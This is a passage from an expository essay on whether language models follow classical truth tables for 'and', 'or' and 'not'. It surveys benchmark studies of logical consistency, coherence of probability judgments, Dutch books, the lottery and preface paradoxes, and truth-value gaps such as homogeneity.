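| Model chooses a compound, after reasoning | 69.9% | 62.3% | 14.3% | 45.8% | 48.1% |
| Program combines the model's judgments | 71.8% | 84.0% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% |

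Some of the gain comes from parts of the method other than the truth tables. Adjusting the scores using training examples added 1.2 points of Macro-F1, and requiring exactly one right option added 3.6 points over applying the truth tables to each option separately. Most of the gain remains after subtracting both, so the model's judgments of the simple answers contained much information that it did not use when choosing between compounds.

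The order of the scores also suggests that the model does not combine its own judgments by the truth tables. If it did, it should do better on OR than on AND, because a mistake about one answer can make the verdict on an AND option wrong, while the verdict on an OR option can still be right if the other answer is plausible. The model does score higher on OR when the program combines its judgments, but it scores higher on AND when it judges the compound options itself.

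Junias and Pacheco suggest an explanation from psychology. According to the theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the situations in which a statement is true. They can often hold a conjunction in mind as one situation, but must keep several in mind for a disjunction. This fits the lower scores on OR. But NEITHER/NOR also describes just one situation, in which both answers are wrong, so explaining the low scores there requires the further assumption that negation itself is difficult. Those scores are below chance, which looks more like the result of overlooking "neither" than of overloading memory.

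The method also raised scores on a reading-comprehension test from 47.6 to 75.6 and helped four other models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which was a leading model of 2026. The newest model in either study, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had to answer with a single letter, so the results don't show that the leading models of late 2026 fail in the same way.

Multiple-choice answers don't supply the entries for a verdict table, because picking option B as the best of four is different from assenting to it. A model that picks B might reject all four options if asked about each one separately.

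### Comparing a model with itself

Ghosh and colleagues come closer to a verdict table, because they ask for verdicts on whole statements and compare them with the model's own verdicts on the components. Write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and *v*(A) for the model's answer to A. The model is consistent if

*v*(A and B) = min(*v*(A), *v*(B)) and *v*(A or B) = max(*v*(A), *v*(B)).

Taking the minimum for conjunction and the maximum for disjunction applies the truth tables to the model's answers instead of to facts, since the minimum is 1 only if both answers are 1 and the maximum is 0 only if both are 0. Ghosh and colleagues give an example in which a model rejects a fact and then accepts a conjunction that contains it, one of the outright contradictions in the table above.

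The models they tested most fully were Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Gemma 2B, all released in 2023 or early 2024. These models were often inconsistent, particularly on statements that combined several operators. Even a high score would not have shown that a model follows a logic, since a model that always answers yes would also get one.

### Longer conjunctions

The effect of a compound statement's length on a model's accuracy depends on whether the statement is true. Suppose a model judges each conjunct correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, and combines its judgments perfectly. If a conjunction has ten true conjuncts, the model accepts it with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If exactly one of the ten is false, the model wrongly accepts the conjunction only when it misjudges the false conjunct and judges the other nine correctly, which has probability 0.02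 × 0.98⁹, or less than 2%. For disjunctions, the false ones are harder. A single average for "long statements" may therefore mainly reflect how many of them were true.

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, avoid this by making half their statements true at every length. One statement might be that there are sets A, B and C such that A is an element of B, B is an element of C, and C is an element of A. This is false in standard set theory, because sets cannot be elements of one another in a circle. Deleting any one of the three conjuncts makes the statement true.

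Their basic collection has 5,088 such statements, with 3 to 15 sets and 2 to 10 conjuncts. A model can't judge them by checking one conjunct at a time, since "A is an element of B" is neither true nor false until we know which sets A and B are. The right verdict depends on how the conjuncts are related, as it does in Quine's blind cells. The tester can make a false statement harder by lengthening its shortest circle, since the circle's length is the number of conjuncts a model has to consider together to refute the statement.

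Another collection uses De Morgan's law, by which "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A or not B". Its statements deny that, for all sets, at least one of several relations fails. This is equivalent to saying that there are sets for which all the relations hold, but it uses "or" in place of "and". Giving a model the same statement in both forms would show whether it uses "and", "or" and "not" consistently.

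Ibragimov and colleagues tested models up to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from early 2025. When the models could reason freely, some replied that the truth of the statement "depends on the values of the variables". They appeared to suspend judgment because they misread the statement. The words "there are sets such that" bind the variables, so the statement has a definite truth value.

### Arguments that use "or"

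An argument can test the table for "or" by working from the compound statement back to one of its parts. In a disjunctive syllogism, such as the argument about Jane's show and John's book, a speaker who accepts "A or B" and rejects A should accept B. In the invalid counterpart, the speaker accepts both "A or B" and A, then concludes that B is false.

Wang and Shi tested both arguments on models from 2023 and 2024. The figures below include versions with "may" and "must".

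| | Correctly accepts the valid argument | Correctly rejects the invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 66% |
| OpenAI o1 | 90% | 92% |

(The figures for Mistral and Llama are average probabilities of the right answer, and those for Gemini and o1 come from a smaller sample of questions.)

Mistral leaned towards yes and Llama towards no. Gemini's results are harder to interpret. Both arguments are valid if "or" means "one or the other but not both", as in "soup or salad". This "or" has a truth table too, so Gemini may have been following a different rule for "or" about a third of the time.

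The arguments with "if" count against this explanation. Instead of "Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book", they say "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". Told that Jane is watching a show, Gemini wrongly concluded that John isn't reading about 36% of the time, although the premise contains no "or". The mistake may therefore belong to the pattern of argument and not the word. (People make the same mistake with "if", often because they take it to mean "if and only if".)

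Accuracy depended heavily on whether an argument contained "may" or "must". Over all the arguments, including those with "if", o1 scored 100% with neither word, 100% with "may" and 77% with "must". One explanation is that the "must" arguments are easy to misread. Here is an example: either it is certain that Jane is watching a show or it is certain that John is reading a book; it is not certain that Jane is watching; so it is certain that John is reading. The argument is valid, but if a reader takes the first premise to mean only that one or the other is certainly true, the conclusion no longer follows, because each could still be uncertain on its own.

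### Errors that people make too

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models make the same reasoning mistakes as people. For example, suppose a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and suppose also that she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever. But she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever, and both premises would still be true.

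According to the erotetic theory of reasoning, which treats reasoning as answering questions, people make this mistake because they treat the "or" premise as a question about which alternative is true. When they hear that she is quiet, they take this as an answer, because "quiet" appears in only one alternative. They drop "tall and athletic" too early and are left with "quiet and clever".

Richardson and colleagues used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems that should produce such mistakes. They gave the problems to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked what, if anything, followed. On average, 40.6% of the models' answers followed from the premises. This percentage did not correlate with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But models with higher ratings tended to have a larger share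 of errors that matched the theory's predictions, with a moderate correlation of 0.36.

These results don't show that better models reason worse. The problems were chosen to mislead, and the share of errors that match a human fallacy can rise because models make fewer errors of other kinds. One model gave valid answers 91.7% of the time, so the errors were avoidable. Richardson and colleagues also limited the reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thought, far fewer than some models now use.

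The order of the premises also mattered. When Richardson and colleagues reversed it, 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's became correct answers. Some of these answers would probably have changed if the same question had just been repeated, but the effect was statistically significant for most of the models. In classical logic and most of its rivals, the order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them. So although these errors are regular, they aren't evidence of a nonclassical logic. They suggest that the models tend to drop alternatives, in a way that depends on what they read first.

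Models do much better when they only have to recognise a valid argument. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, gave models three to five premises and asked which of six conclusions followed. In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 96% of the time and GPT-4o 87%. Replacing ordinary words with nonsense such as "all raths are uffish" barely changed their accuracy, so the models were not relying on knowledge of the world.

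The same models were poor at showing why an invalid argument is invalid. They had to describe a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, much like finding the right row of a truth table. Gemini succeeded 13% of the time and GPT-4o 10%. Some failures were only formatting errors, but 73% of the wrong answers were correctly formatted descriptions of a world that didn't meet these conditions.

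Qwen3-32B was the exception, scoring 97% on recognising valid arguments and 89% on describing such worlds. Its written reasoning was on average 7.5 times as long as that of the other models. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't prove that longer reasoning caused the higher scores. But long reasoning is now common, so the low scores of 2025 are poor evidence about current models.

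### What people understand by "or"

A model can also depart from the truth table for "or" because it uses the word as people do. If a friend says her keys are in the kitchen or the car, we assume she doesn't know which, because if she did, naming the one place would be shorter and more helpful. So if we know she has just seen them in the kitchen, her statement sounds wrong, even though it is true by the truth table.

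"Or" often suggests that the speaker doesn't know which option is true. Many philosophers and linguists explain this by what we expect of a cooperative speaker, not by the meaning of "or". A quizmaster can say "The answer is Rome or Paris, and I know which" without contradicting herself. The suggestion that only one option is true often has a similar explanation. Someone who says that a parcel will come on Monday or Tuesday usually means only one of those days, but "Monday or Tuesday, or both" makes sense if there might be two deliveries.

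Sentences with "may" are more puzzling. "You may have tea or coffee" normally means that a guest may have tea, that she may have coffee, and that she can choose between them. Linguists call this free choice. In standard logics of permission, the sentence means only that at least one of the two is allowed.

We can't simply add free choice to such a logic as a law, because any permission would then imply every other. If you may have tea, then by the usual rules you may have tea or the whole cake, since allowing one is enough. By free choice, you may then have the whole cake. Some theorists therefore treat free choice as an inference about what the speaker intends, while others build it into the meaning of the words and change the logic. On the second view, a model that draws the inference isn't making a mistake about "or", and its verdicts may be evidence of a nonclassical logic.

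*Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and models judge such sentences. In its scenarios, there are three open boxes and a closed mystery box with the same contents as one of them. Suppose all three open boxes contain a yellow ball and no blue one. A character who can see them says, "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball." This is true by the truth table for "or", because the mystery box must contain a yellow ball. But the character knows that it doesn't contain a blue one, and people often call the sentence "bad".

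If one of the open boxes contains a blue ball as well as a yellow one, the character still knows that the mystery box contains a yellow ball, but it could now contain a blue one too. People accept the sentence more often in this case. So in the first case, they object partly because the sentence mentions a possibility that the character can rule out, as well as because she knows more than she says.

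Models from 2022 and 2023 already showed some of these human patterns. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the fit by *R*², the share of the variation in people's acceptance rates that the model's rates predict.

| | "Contains A or B", with the answer known | "It is possible that it contains A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.90 | 0.75 |

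The models matched people well on the plain "or" but unevenly on free choice. A high *R*² means only that the models' acceptance rates rose and fell with people's; the models may still have accepted the sentences more or less often than people did. The models were also less reliable than people on most of the control questions, which had clear right answers.

In the case with only yellow balls, a tester could record assent to "yellow", dissent from "blue" and an apparent dissent from "yellow or blue". That would look like one of the outright contradictions, even though "bad" may only mean "misleading". Asking whether the sentence is true, rather than good to say, should help, but people sometimes call a misleading sentence false. A bet makes the difference clearer. Someone who bets that the keys are in the kitchen or the car wins if they are in the kitchen. A model that agrees she has won,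 but rejects the same "or" statement in conversation, is following the truth table and objecting to the choice of words.

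## Confidence levels and why uncertainty does not combine by a table

Quine's tables divide a speaker's attitudes into three verdicts, but confidence comes in degrees. Suppose a speaker's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. She assents to a statement when its probability is 0.8 or more, dissents when it is 0.2 or less, and suspends judgment in between. Her verdicts still break the tables for "and" and "or".

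### Verdicts from thresholds

Suppose she gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, so that she suspends on both. If A and B exclude each other, like "mouse" and "chipmunk" in Quine's dark house, "A and B" has probability 0 and "A or B" has probability 1, so she dissents from the first and assents to the second. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other, "A and B" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and "A or B" has probability 0.75, so she suspends on both compounds. Quine's blind cells arise because the probability of a compound depends on how much A and B overlap, which their separate probabilities don't determine.

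The overlap also matters in rows where Quine's tables give a definite verdict. If A and B are independent and each has a probability of 0.85, she accepts both but suspends on their conjunction, which has a probability of about 0.72. If each instead has a probability of 0.2, she denies both but suspends on "A or B", which has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The rows that mix suspension with another verdict can fail too. If she thinks it 80% likely that a parcel will come today and 22% likely that it will rain, she accepts the first statement and suspends on the second. Under Quine's table, she must then suspend on the conjunction. But if the two are independent, the conjunction is 17.6% likely, so she denies it.

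| Her verdicts on the components | Possible verdicts on "A and B" | Possible verdicts on "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| assent to both | assent or suspension | assent |
| assent to one, suspension on the other | suspension or dissent | assent |
| assent to one, dissent from the other | dissent | assent |
| suspension on both | suspension or dissent | assent or suspension |
| suspension on one, dissent from the other | dissent | assent or suspension |
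| dissent from both | dissent | suspension or dissent |

In Quine's nine-row layout, each table would now have four blind cells instead of one.

She still accepts every law of classical logic. "A or not A" has probability 1 however uncertain she is about A, and the absurd sentence that Berger's speaker accepted, "(S and not S) or (S and not S)", has probability 0. Her verdicts follow classical logic even though they break the tables, unlike those of Berger's speakers, who obey the tables without having a recognisable logic. So a model that accepts two statements but suspends judgment on their conjunction may be neither confused nor following a nonclassical logic.

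### The rules that survive

The table for "not" holds because P(not A) = 1 − P(A). If A has a probability of at least 0.8, "not A" has at most 0.2, and if A lies between the thresholds, so does "not A". The table also requires the upper threshold to be as far from 1 as the lower one is from 0. If she assented only at 0.9 but still dissented at 0.2, she would deny a statement with probability 0.15 and suspend judgment on its negation, which has probability 0.85. A model that needs more confidence to say yes than to say no could therefore break the table for "not" even if its probabilities were coherent, meaning that they obeyed the laws of probability.

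Two other rules hold wherever the thresholds are set. "A and B" can't be true unless A is, so it can't be more probable than A. Anyone who denies A because its probability falls below a threshold must therefore also deny "A and B". "A or B" is true whenever A is, so anyone who accepts A by a threshold must also accept "A or B".

The probability of a conjunction always lies within these limits:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

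The upper limit holds because the conjunction implies each component. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the overlap twice, so P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). Since P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, which is the lower limit. Two statements at 0.85 can therefore have a conjunction anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85. It reaches 0.85 if they are true in exactly the same circumstances, as two reports copied from one source might be.

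Our speaker can't accept two statements and deny their conjunction, because the lower limit on the conjunction's probability is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. With laxer thresholds she could. If she assented at 0.6 and dissented at 0.4, she would accept two independent statements that each have a probability of 0.6 and deny their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.36. In general, if she assents at *t* and dissents at 1 − *t*, this can't happen when *t* is above 2/3.

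Adding statements to a conjunction can lower its probability. If *n* statements each have a probability of at least *p*, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or 0 if that is negative. For four statements at 0.8, this minimum is 0.2, so our speaker can accept all four and deny their conjunction.

### The lottery and the preface

A lottery with five equally likely tickets and one winner has this effect. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.8, so she accepts it, and she accepts the same statement about each of the other tickets. But she is certain that one of the five will win. If she had to accept the conjunction of everything she accepts, she would accept a contradiction. The philosopher Henry Kyburg devised this paradox in the early 1960s. Raising the threshold doesn't solve it, because a large enough lottery produces the same paradox for any threshold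 below 1.

In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author stands by every claim in her book but writes in the preface that it surely contains mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she gives each a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Her claims could all be true together, unlike the statements about the tickets. Readers usually find such a preface modest rather than absurd.

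Kyburg replied by giving up the rule that we should accept the conjunction of whatever we accept, and he called attachment to the rule "conjunctivitis". His reply fits the Lockean thesis, which says that it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) attributes the thesis to Richard Foley. On the Lockean view, a belief still supports anything that follows from it alone, since the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. But when an argument has many premises, someone can believe every one, see that the argument is valid and still reasonably not believe the conclusion.

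Others keep the rule and deny that high probability is enough for belief. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) discusses an account in which beliefs depend on a question. An answer is ruled out if the answers more probable than it have a total probability that reaches the threshold, and one believes only that one of the remaining answers is true. If the question is which ticket will win, the five answers are equally probable, so none is ruled out and our speaker doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, "no" has a probability of 0.8, which reaches the threshold by itself, so she does believe that ticket 1 will lose. The account has a serious drawback in the preface case. If the question is which of the 300 claims are true, the author believes that at most four are false but does not believe any particular claim.

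Hannes Leitgeb's reply requires beliefs to be stable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) explain in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* that a stable belief's probability must stay above the threshold when the person supposes anything they do not disbelieve. Someone who thinks ticket 2 might win can't rule out that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. If they suppose this, the probability that ticket 1 will lose falls to one half, so their belief that it will lose is unstable. Dies and colleagues defined degrees of stability and estimated them from the internal states of 12 models. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, when a user challenged beliefs of equal probability, the less stable ones changed more on average.

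These replies imply different verdicts on "Ticket 1 will lose" in the same lottery. Kyburg would let a speaker assent to it, while under Leitgeb's condition she would suspend judgment. A model that gave either verdict would agree with a respected philosophical position.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* tests whether models accept the inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B". The inference is invalid because two independent statements that each have probability 0.6 have a conjunction with probability 0.36. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it at least 99% of the time, and the average over 29 models was 52% when the premises were about two people going to the same party. When the premises said that one person would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation, the average fell to 39%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from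 96% to 56%. The paper attributes this drop to wording. But someone who gives a presentation at an event nearly always attends it, so the conjunction is about as probable as the presentation, and many of the answers marked wrong were sensible.

### Asking models for probabilities

To find out whether a model's verdicts reflect coherent probabilities, a tester has to ask for the probabilities. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a forecaster gives 0.40 to one event and 0.50 to a second event that can't happen without the first. These probabilities are incoherent, but under our thresholds both verdicts would be suspension, so the verdicts alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

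Most studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number, because the probability that it writes a sentence is not its confidence that the sentence is true. Hofweber and colleagues also make this distinction.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and asked separately about A, B and compounds of the two. They then combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, including

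P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

In people, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, like the upper one, usually come out near zero, while sums with an extra plus term, like the lower one, come out too high. The models showed the same pattern, with smaller errors in the larger models.

Zhu and Griffiths explain it by a pull towards the middle of the scale. According to a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler, people estimate a probability from *N* imagined cases and combine the result with a prior guess of one half, whose strength is β. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

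(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β).

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.1 becomes 0.18. Each term in a sum contributes an extra 0.1, with the same sign as the term. These extras cancel when there are equal numbers of plus and minus terms, and leave 0.1 when there is one more plus than minus.

A pull of this kind doesn't affect the results of some simple tests. The answers for A and "not A" still add up to 1, since 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 do. A conjunction still never gets a higher figure than either of its components, because the pull preserves the order of the probabilities. So a model can pass the checks for "not" and "and" and still have incoherent probabilities.

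*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks, including the limits for conjunctions given above. It counts an inconsistency as a failure if it is at least as serious as giving an event a probability of 50% and its negation 60%. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed these checks at the following rates.

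| Check | Failures |
|---|---|
| A and "not A" add up to 1 | 58% |
| A reworded version of A gets the same probability | 56% |
| "A and B" is within its limits | 24% |
| "A or B" is within its limits | 48% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% |

Rewording a question caused nearly as many failures as negating it, so most of the failures with "not" may have come from unstable forecasts. The failure rate for "and" is lower partly because the test is easier. If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, any probability from 0 to 0.5 for "A and B" will pass.

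Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts so that they obeyed a chosen rule. The corrected forecasts followed that rule better, but did not reliably improve on the other rules or in accuracy. Training the model may work better than correcting its forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for forecasting outcomes reduced its failures on the same tests, although the training did not target consistency.

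### How large the errors are in recent models

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" 0.6, and these are treated as fair prices. A bettor could sell the model a ticket worth $1 if A is true for 70 cents, and a ticket worth $1 if A is false for 60 cents. The bettor would collect $1.30 and pay out $1 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

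*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked fifteen models for the probabilities of 14 events concerning a stock's return the next day, each in a separate conversation. It measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked that a bettor could make against a model's probabilities. A profit of 0.01 means that one could make the probabilities coherent without moving any of them by more than one percentage point. The average incoherence was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' accuracy differed much less.

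For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical in all five runs, so chance was not the main cause of the incoherence. Adding events that involved two stocks made its probabilities less coherent. So did irrelevant remarks by the user, especially a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Asking about all 14 events in one conversation removed nearly all the incoherence. A single conversation also helped the models that Filbry and colleagues tested.

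In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as an exam. For 14 models, the two figures added up to between 4 and 17 points more than 100% on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added up to 5 and 8 points less than 100%. Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism and a sum below it pessimism, but the sum can't show this, because a model that gives success 70% and failure 45% may be overestimating either one. When the question stated the probability, every model repeated it and the error disappeared.

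The same study found few failures on conjunctions. Five models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in at most 10% of cases. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy, and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1980s. But a low average can hide a complete failure on a particular wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev had to judge whether it was more probable that a woman had a certain job or that she had the job and also belonged to an activist group. It was right all 500 times with the original wording and wrong all 500 times with an edited version. It may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A.

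The way a tester obtains a probability can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label X, they asked in separate requests whether the text's label was X and whether it was not X, which gave 480 pairs of answers. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, they compared the probabilities it stated with the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next token.

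| | Average gap between the sum and 100% | Above 50% for both X and "not X" | Below 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 12.2 points | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | 29.3 points | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |

A tester who relied on the next-token figures would conclude that Qwen often denies both a statement and its negation, but the stated figures suggest that it more often accepts both.

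Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. A pull towards one half could produce this. To raise the total by 0.14, it would have to move the average for a single label from 0.33 to 0.38 and the average for "Y or Z" from 0.67 to 0.62, which matches Li and colleagues' figures for Jev. But the pull doesn't explain Jev's "not" statements. "Not X" means the same as "Y or Z" here, so its average should also have been 0.62, but it was 0.67.

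Some apparent incoherence comes from the design of a test. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked a model two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where a singer was born. They then supplied the correct country and asked only for its capital. They measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, and in 31% of cases the model was less confident about the second, supposedly easier question. They count this as a violation of probability theory, but a coherent model could show the same pattern. If it is sure that a singer born in Chad was born in France, it can be more confident in answering "Paris" to the full question than in naming Chad's capital.

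Other incoherence comes from instability, which averaging would reduce. Potash separated the two kinds of incoherence by asking some questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, whereas many of Gemini's stayed the same. On problems where the claim was a conjunction and the evidence was described only in words, Gemini's direct estimates for the conjunction tended to be lower than its estimates for the parts implied. DeepSeek V4-Pro's tended to be higher. If both models accepted claims at the same probability threshold, Gemini would tend to accept too few conjunctions, given its own estimates for the parts, and DeepSeek too many.

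## Not known versus neither true nor false

A probability of one half suits a speaker who can't tell whether a statement is true, but not one who has all the facts and still won't say yes or no. Suppose five patients took a drug, and three improved and two didn't. If asked whether the patients improved, many people would resist both "yes" and "no", although there is nothing left to find out. Quine's tables record their response as suspension, just as they do for someone who hasn't seen the results.

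### Five reasons to suspend judgment

A model may suspend judgment because it lacks a fact, such as whether the number of stars in the universe is even, which nobody knows, or because the premises in the prompt don't settle the question. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model given a problem that asked for a total in dollars but included no price. The model replied that the total could not be determined when the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, but answered $42 when it added that Jones sells each item for $3. The change in premises changed the answer, while the model's knowledge of the world stayed the same.

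A model may also hedge, meaning it leans towards an answer but does not give it, as when models answer "unknown" even though the premises determine the answer.

Sometimes a single word makes it hard to say whether a statement is true. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a vague word as one with a single meaning but unclear boundaries. "Tall" is vague because no particular height makes a person tall. An ambiguous word has several meanings, so asking which one the speaker intends may settle the matter, but asking what someone means by "tall" usually won't.

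Finally, a statement may have a truth-value gap, meaning it is neither true nor false even though all the relevant facts are known. The statement about the patients is one candidate. The philosopher Peter Strawson discussed another, "The King of France is bald", and *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions* (2025) formalizes his reasoning. On his view, the statement presupposes that France has a king. Since France has none, both this statement and "The King of France is not bald" lack a truth value. Bertrand Russell had earlier counted the first statement as false.

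Whichever of the five reasons a speaker has for suspending on A, they should normally suspend on "not A" too, although a speaker who is hedging should lean the opposite way on "not A" from how they lean on A. So testing negation alone can't show why a model suspended, and testing conjunctions is more informative.

| Reason for suspending on A | Example of A | Verdict on "A and B", when B is undecided for the same reason |
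|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | "The number of stars is even" | suspend, or deny if the two are unlikely to be true together |
| The premises leave it open | "Ana lives in Lisbon", given only that she lives in Portugal | leave open, unless the premises exclude the combination |
| The model hedges | "This mushroom is edible", when the model is fairly sure that it is | suspend or deny, and lean towards it no more than towards A |
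| The word is vague | "He is tall", of a man of middling height | suspend, unless no way of drawing the boundaries makes both true |
| The facts are complete | "The patients improved", when three of five did | usually still neither true nor false |

Long conjunctions can separate ignorance from vagueness. If ten coins are hidden under ten cups, you suspend judgment on whether each one shows heads, but you deny that all ten do, because the probability is only 1 in 1,024. If a man is a borderline case of ten unrelated vague words, including "tall", "bald" and "rich", then on most theories of vagueness the statement that all ten words apply to him is no more false than each of the ten separate statements.

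### When some of the patients improved

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise the gap in statements about "the patients". If all the patients improved, "The patients improved" is true and "The patients didn't improve" is false. If none did, the first is false and the second is true. If only some did, both statements are neither true nor false. Linguists call this pattern homogeneity. Statements with "all" have no such gap. If three of the five improved, "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true.

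The test has 100 short scenarios about groups of 4 to 10 people, animals or things. Each scenario appears in ten versions, so there are 1,000 items. The versions differ only in whether all, some or none of the group have the property, and in whether the statement uses "the", "all" or "some", with or without "not". The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Neither". Nakshbandi and colleagues avoided the label "Unknown" because no information is missing when only some of the group have the property.

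Nakshbandi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All seven were almost perfect on statements with "all" and on groups whose members were all alike. For the mixed groups, the researchers sorted each pair of answers into one of six patterns.

| Pattern | "The patients improved" | "The patients didn't improve" | Average share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | neither | neither | 5% | 15% (Gemma 2) |
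| Mixed | one "neither" and one "false", in either order | | 36% | 74% (Gemma 2) |
| Collapse | false | false | 38% | 63% (Mistral) |
| Existential | true | false or neither | 13% | 39% (Yi 1.5) |
| Universal | false or neither | true | 8% | 27% (Mistral) |
| Inconsistent | true | true | under 1% | 1% (Mistral) |

The existential pattern fits a speaker who takes "the patients" to mean "some of the patients", as some preschool children do. The universal pattern fits a speaker who takes "the patients" to mean "all the patients" and the negated statement to mean "not all the patients".

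The models answered "neither" for 40% of the positive statements but only 8% of the negated ones, 84% of which they called false. One patient who improved is a clear counterexample to "The patients didn't improve" if it means that none did. But two who didn't improve are equally clear counterexamples to "The patients improved" if it means that all did, and the models still answered "neither" more often for the positive statements.

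The collapse pattern breaks Quine's table for "not", but it isn't a contradiction in classical logic. "All of them improved" and "None of them improved" can both be false, like the two statements about the half-lit house. The models' explanations in another part of the study suggest that they often read the statements as "all" and "none". When they called the positive statement false, 92% of their explanations restated it with "all" or a similar word. For the negated statement, 48% restated it as "none". Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models correctly identify when the statements are true, and then treat "not true" as "false".

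That conclusion is plausible, but it is less clear that the models made a mistake. In an experiment by Lyn Tieu, Manuel Križ and Emmanuel Chemla, 23 of 25 adults rejected both statements about mixed groups when they could only accept or reject them. Other experiments have found that adults often choose a middle answer when they have one. But Nakshbandi and colleagues report no human answers to their items, and they instructed each model to be "a strict logician", which may have encouraged it to read "the" as "all". The 15% figure therefore compares the models with a linguistic theory rather than with how often people would say "neither".

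The models did resemble people in some ways. They accepted the positive statement 25% of the time when all but one of the group had the property, 9% when about half did and 6% when only one did. They also accepted it more often for actions (23%) than for properties such as colour (2%). People say "The audience laughed" without checking that everyone laughed, but they are less likely to call a set of hearts red when some are black.

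Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three other prompts.

| Prompt | Both "neither" | Both "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 5% | 38% |
| The homogeneity rule stated | 11% | 53% |
| Reasoning before answering | 1% | 55% |
| Listing each member before answering | 14% | 32% |

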